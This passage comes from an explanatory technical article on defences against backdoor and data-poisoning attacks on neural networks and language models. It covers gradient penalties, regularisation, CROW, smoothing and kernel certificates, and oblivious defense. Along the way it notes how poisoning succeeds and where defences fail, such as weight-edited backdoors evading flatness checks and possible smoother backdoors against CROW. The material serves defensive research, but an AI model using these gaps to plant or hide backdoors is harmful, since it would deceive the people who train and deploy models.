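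The backdoor probably returned partly because the network fits its labels more closely as training continues, which weakens the penalty on the loss gradient. The poisoning method may also have contributed. The training program made a new random selection of images to poison in every epoch, giving each image outside the target class a 2% chance. Over 90 epochs, about 84% of those images carried the trigger at least once, and over 450 epochs nearly all of them did. The longer run therefore gave the network a greater variety of poisoned images as well as more training. Granziol also tested a fixed set of poisoned images, which is closer to what an attacker who can only contribute data could do. The attack was slightly less successful and the results were otherwise similar, but the comparison of training lengths used the changing selection.

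Data augmentation did not stop the backdoor by itself, but combining it with the penalty substantially raised the poison fraction needed for an effective attack. The published code adds the trigger after cropping and mirroring the image, so augmentation never cuts off or moves the trigger, which may explain why augmentation alone achieved so little. The penalty also worked against a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, reducing attack success by more than it reduced clean accuracy.

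There is some evidence that a penalty too weak to remove a backdoor can still make it easier to detect. Granziol compared the trigger with the input directions in which the loss curves most strongly, where a match of 1 would mean that the directions coincide. For fixed poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the best match rose from 0.50 without a penalty to 0.94 with τ = 10,000 at 1% poison, and from 0.38 to 0.95 at 2%.

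### The effect of a longer length scale

For a Gaussian-shaped kernel, Granziol interprets the gradient penalty as an increase in the length scale ℓ. He argues that this reduces the number of triggered inputs that are near-clones of the poisoned examples, meaning that they lie much less than one length scale away. But a longer length scale makes more triggered inputs count as near-clones. If ℓ grows from 1 to 3, for example, a distance of 0.3 falls from 30% of the length scale to 10%.

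The earlier calculation with a clean truck and a patched truck suggests a better explanation for why the penalty works. A longer length scale also makes the patched truck more similar to clean trucks. Tripling ℓ raises a similarity of 0.9 to 0.988. With a ridge of 0.1 and very many clean trucks, the output at the patched truck then falls from 0.35 to −0.61, so the prediction changes from "deer" back to "truck".

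Adding smoothness removes a backdoor only if the model is allowed to leave some labels unfitted. Without a ridge, the fitted function still reproduces the poisoned label at every length scale. The table is at least consistent with this, since the strongest penalty protected the network only in the shorter run, when the network presumably fitted its training labels less closely.

### Limits on complexity

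The simplest way to add smoothness is to strengthen the ridge penalty, but experimental results are mixed on whether this helps. In Granziol and Flynn's linear model, a stronger ridge always lowers the average weight along the trigger, though changing the poison fraction has a much larger effect. But near 1% poison, a stronger ridge tended to make the attack more successful, as described earlier.

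*Backdoor Learning Curves* reports a more encouraging result: for a range of model complexity settings, clean accuracy stays high while the backdoor is ineffective. Lelle's experiments on language models agree with this. In them, a lower LoRA rank halved the success of a backdoor near its threshold.

The results are compatible because the effect of a ridge depends on the strength of the backdoor. In the shared-trigger calculation, the ridge erases the backdoor only if it exceeds *ma*², where *m* is the number of poisoned examples and *a* is the size of the trigger. A weaker ridge can leave the backdoor in place and make the model's answers more consistent, including its wrong answers on triggered inputs. An owner who doesn't know *m* or *a* can't directly tell whether a given ridge exceeds this threshold, and clean accuracy can be high whether or not it does.

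### Related methods

Adversarial training, like the gradient penalty, discourages steep slopes in the loss, because it trains against the worst change of a small length ε, which raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓ*L*‖. But adversarial training searches the whole neighbourhood of each training image, so it can find steepness that the gradient at the image misses. In Manoj and Blum's MNIST experiment, where the changes it searched included the attacker's trigger, it prevented the backdoor at 5% poison.

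Other methods make the network smoother in its weights by moving it to a flatter minimum of the loss. Karim and colleagues nearly eliminated a backdoor this way, but clean accuracy fell somewhat. However, a backdoored network does not have to be at a sharp minimum. Granziol and Flynn describe work by Hong and colleagues (2022), who planted backdoors by editing a network's weights directly. These networks' largest curvatures were up to 100 times smaller than those of networks with ordinary backdoors. Searching for flat minima could therefore miss a backdoor planted by a dishonest trainer.

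In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) train language models for a different kind of smoothness, in how their internal state changes from one layer to the next. They found that a trigger makes these changes more abrupt in a backdoored model. Their method fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean text and penalises abrupt changes under adversarial perturbations. It requires no knowledge of the trigger, and it substantially reduced attack success in several models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. An attacker who knows about the penalty might be able to plant a backdoor with smoother internal changes.

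### Averaging over noisy training sets

The evidence for all these methods comes from experiments, and a different attack could defeat them. A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular prediction. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which a model's prediction is correct and has a certificate.

*Randomised smoothing* obtains certificates by averaging over random noise. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, apply it to the training set and the test input together:

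1. Draw *k* examples at random from the training set, allowing repeats.
2. Add random noise to these examples and to the test image.
3. Train a classifier on the noisy examples and record its answer for the noisy test image.
4. Repeat this many times and return the most common answer.

They trained 10,000 classifiers for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

This guarantee comes from comparing the random collections of examples that come from the clean training set with those that come from the poisoned one. The *total variation distance* *T* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, such as a classifier trained on the collection answering "truck". Each class's share of the votes can therefore change by at most *T*, so the winner stays ahead if it leads by more than 2*T*.

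The next step is to put a bound on *T*. Suppose the attacker has altered *m* of the *n* training images and the test image, each by a distance of at most ε. Pair every draw from the clean set with the draw from the poisoned set that picks the same positions. If *s* of the *k* positions contain poisoned examples, the two collections, together with their test images, are at most ε√(*s* + 1) apart. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, the distance between the two noisy versions is at most

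*T*ₛ = 2Φ( ε√(*s* + 1) / 2σ ) − 1,

where Φ is the normal distribution function. *T* is at most the average of *T*ₛ over the random number *s*. This average has only *k* + 1 terms, although there are *n*^*k* possible draws.

If 100 of 10,000 training images are poisoned, and *k* = 100, ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, each draw contains one poisoned image on average and the bound gives *T* = 0.27. With two classes, the proof then holds for any image where the winning class receives more than 77% of the votes.

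RAB, an earlier method by Weber and colleagues (2023), adds noise to the whole training set without drawing smaller collections from it, so every run includes all 100 poisoned images. With the same noise, *T* rises to 0.99, which is too large to certify anything. To match the bound of 0.27, RAB would need a σ of about 3.7, enough noise to hide most of the content of an image whose pixels range from 0 to 1.

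Total variation is an *f-divergence*, a measure that averages a convex function of the ratio between two probabilities. Rose and Oprea use other f-divergences to obtain tighter certificates than this simple calculation. Their framework can also combine different kinds of noise without a new proof for each combination.

For small changes, *T* is about 0.4 times the size of the change divided by σ. This Lipschitz bound means the average vote varies smoothly with the training data and the test input together. It holds however rough the individual classifiers are, because the smoothness comes entirely from the averaging.

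### How much the smoothing certificate covers

In distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, Rose and Oprea's method kept a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned, while RAB's became trivial once the poisoned fraction passed 0.5%. This is a large improvement, but 45% is still low for two classes. A classifier that always answers "1" has a certified accuracy of about 50%, because poisoning the training data can't change its answer.

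The attacker in this comparison could change images but not labels, so the result doesn't cover the usual kind of backdoor, in which a patched truck is labelled "deer". In a separate experiment, the attacker could change both the images and the labels of training examples, but not the test input. Adding random noise to the labels as well as the images extended the certificates for 1s and 7s to poison fractions of up to 3.5%. Label noise helped only on tasks with two classes, probably because each image has one label and a random change destroys all the information in it.

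The size limit ε rules out most of the triggers described so far. The backdoor experiments used ε = 1 for MNIST, which is enough to turn a single pixel from black to white, and ε = 0.5 for CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a three-by-three patch that changes every colour value by 1 has a length of 5.2, about ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. The faint pattern across the whole photograph in the earlier linear example had a length of 4, so it also exceeds the limit, even though a person would hardly notice it.

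A trigger beyond the limit may still fail, but the certificate no longer guarantees that it will. Raising the limit, ε, requires proportionally more noise for the same guarantee, and too much noise makes the images impossible to classify. In Rose and Oprea's MNIST experiments without a trigger at test time, limiting each change to ε = 1 gave much stronger certificates than allowing changes of any size. At ε = 2, nearly all of this advantage was gone.

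Training each classifier on a random draw of examples, without adding noise, can still protect against triggers of any size if few training examples are poisoned. Jia and colleagues (2021) developed this method, which is a special case of Rose and Oprea's framework. In the worst case, a single poisoned example in a draw lets the attacker decide that classifier's vote. With 1% poison and draws of 20 images, 82% of the draws contain no poison, so at most 18% of the votes on any input can differ from those of classifiers trained on clean data. If the winner leads by more than 36 percentage points, clean training would have given the same answer, even for a truck with a large patch. That answer is usually "truck", because a network trained without poison rarely mistakes a patched truck for a deer.

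Here clean data do dilute the poison, as premise 3 requires. If only 20 of 10,000 images are poisoned, draws of 100 images also leave 82% of the classifiers free of poison. More clean data therefore allow larger draws with the same protection, but each classifier learns from very few images. A single network trained on the whole dataset lacks this protection because every poisoned example affects the same weights.

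### Bounding every entry of the kernel

A second kind of certificate uses the mathematics of very wide networks directly. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) consider networks trained with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − *yf*(*x*)) and a penalty on the norm. In the infinite-width limit, the trained network is a *support vector machine*, a classifier whose output is

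*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *y*ᵢαᵢ*Q*(*x*, *x*ᵢ), with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ *C*,

where *Q* is the neural tangent kernel. The constant *C* limits the weight of each training example, and a smaller *C* means stronger regularisation. A poisoned example can therefore contribute at most *C* times its kernel value to a prediction. In kernel regression without a ridge, the weights have no such limit.

The attacker may change each feature of certain examples by at most δ. This limits how much the inner product of any two examples can change, which gives a lower and an upper bound for every entry of the kernel. To account for the worst allowed attack, the proof minimises the correct class's output over kernel entries within these bounds, using the weights αᵢ that training would produce from the altered kernel.

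This problem is difficult because the attacker's optimisation contains the model's training. Gosch and colleagues replace the training step with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. A training example that the model classifies correctly with an output beyond 1 has weight 0. One that falls short of 1 has weight *C*, and one with an output of exactly 1 may have any weight in between. Two yes-or-no variables per example record which case applies. The unknown weights multiply unknown kernel entries, so the researchers replace each product with a new variable that lies between the product's smallest and largest possible values. The result is a *mixed-integer linear programme*, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If its minimum is above zero, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

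For *m* labelled training examples, the programme has (*m* + 1)² + 5*m* variables. Gosch and colleagues tested it mainly on graph neural networks, which classify an item from its own features and those of linked items. One task was to sort 1,235 research papers into two topics using their abstracts and citations, with 20 labelled papers for training. The programme for this task has 541 variables, 40 of them yes-or-no, and certifying one paper usually took between a few seconds and a minute. With seven topics and 140 labelled papers, certifying one could take up to ten hours. Training on 10,000 pictures of trucks and deer would require about 100 million variables, including 20,000 yes-or-no ones.

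On the small tasks, the certificate worked even when the attacker could slightly alter every labelled example. Graph networks generally had higher certified accuracy than a plain network that ignored the links. When the attacker could poison unlabelled papers in the two-topic task, nearly all the graph networks kept this advantage for changes of up to δ = 0.1 per feature. On artificial graphs, giving each item more neighbours to average over improved certified accuracy against small changes but made it much worse against large ones, perhaps because links also spread an attacker's influence. Changing *C* hardly affected accuracy but could strongly affect robustness, so clean accuracy is again a poor guide to the right amount of regularisation.

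The certificate can fail to prove that a safe model is safe. It lets every kernel entry vary separately within its bounds, so the worst case may combine values that no real dataset could produce. Compared with actual attacks, the certificate was close to exact for small changes but too pessimistic for larger ones. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't change the labels, so it doesn't cover mislabelled trucks even if their patches are tiny. For networks of finite width, the guarantee holds only with high probability and only if the network is wide enough to stay close to the kernel, which excludes networks that learn their features.

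*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) follows the training of a finite network step by step instead of using the kernel approximation. It replaces every pixel with an interval of possible values, so each calculation in training produces an interval, and each weight of the finished network is also an interval. If every possible output for a test image gives the correct class, the prediction is certified against small changes to all training images and the test image.

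However, the intervals become wider than necessary. If a weight and an input both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.81 and 1.21, but FullCert's multiplication rule gives 0.79 to 1.21. This excess width accumulates over thousands of training steps. Lorenz and colleagues also describe an earlier smoothing certificate for a training set of 100 black-and-white images of digits from two classes. It covered changes to a total of two pixels across all the training images and the test image. Certificates have improved since then, but they still apply to much smaller triggers or simpler tasks than those in the attacks that researchers have carried out.

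### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Certificates of this kind don't help a customer who receives a finished model from a dishonest trainer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) study that situation in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The customer can query the model and has some correctly labelled examples, but may be unable to tell whether the model contains a backdoor. The aim is to build a new function that is still accurate and whose errors the attacker could not have chosen.

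The main assumption is that the true function is simple. The suspect model can be as complicated as the attacker likes, as long as it is usually right. In the first method, inputs are strings of bits and answers are +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The method assumes that the true function is close to a function in which every weight is either zero or larger than some threshold.

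The weight of a parity is the average, over all inputs, of the function multiplied by that parity. If a backdoor changes the answer on a share ε of inputs, it changes each weight by at most 2ε. With a threshold of 0.1 and a backdoor that affects 0.1% of inputs, each weight changes by at most 0.002, so the backdoor can neither hide an important parity nor create a false one. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard method from cryptography, finds the parities with large weights by querying the suspect model. At most 100 weights can be 0.1 or more, because the squares of all the weights add up to 1. The customer then estimates these weights from the correctly labelled examples and uses the estimates to build a new function.

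The suspect model supplies only the list of important parities, so a rare exception has almost no effect on the new function. The customer could also avoid the backdoor by training a model from scratch, but finding the right parities from examples alone may be far harder.

Their second method corrects the answer for one input at a time and suits true functions that are close to linear. For a linear function *f* and any shift *z*,

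*f*(*x*) = ½ [ *f*(*x* + *z*) + *f*(*x* − *z*) ].

This identity illustrates how the customer can work out the answer at a suspicious input *x* from the model's answers at other, randomly chosen points, instead of trusting its answer at *x*. If the backdoor affects only a small region, most of these points fall outside it. The actual method combines many answers so that a few extreme ones can't dominate the result. A version for polynomials uses the same principle.

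The backdoor along an unused direction shows why the model must be accurate around the triggered input as well as on ordinary data. That backdoored model is linear, so applying the identity to a patched truck gives the attacker's answer whatever shift is used. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the suspect model is close to the true function throughout the region containing the input. Testing the model on clean photographs can't confirm this assumption if the photographs never vary along the trigger direction.

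It is also unclear how to apply either method to photographs or text, because nobody has shown that the true rule for telling trucks from deer is close to a low-degree polynomial or to a sum of a few parities. If the customer knows that the true function has one of these forms, they can use that knowledge to remove a backdoor that no efficient test could detect.
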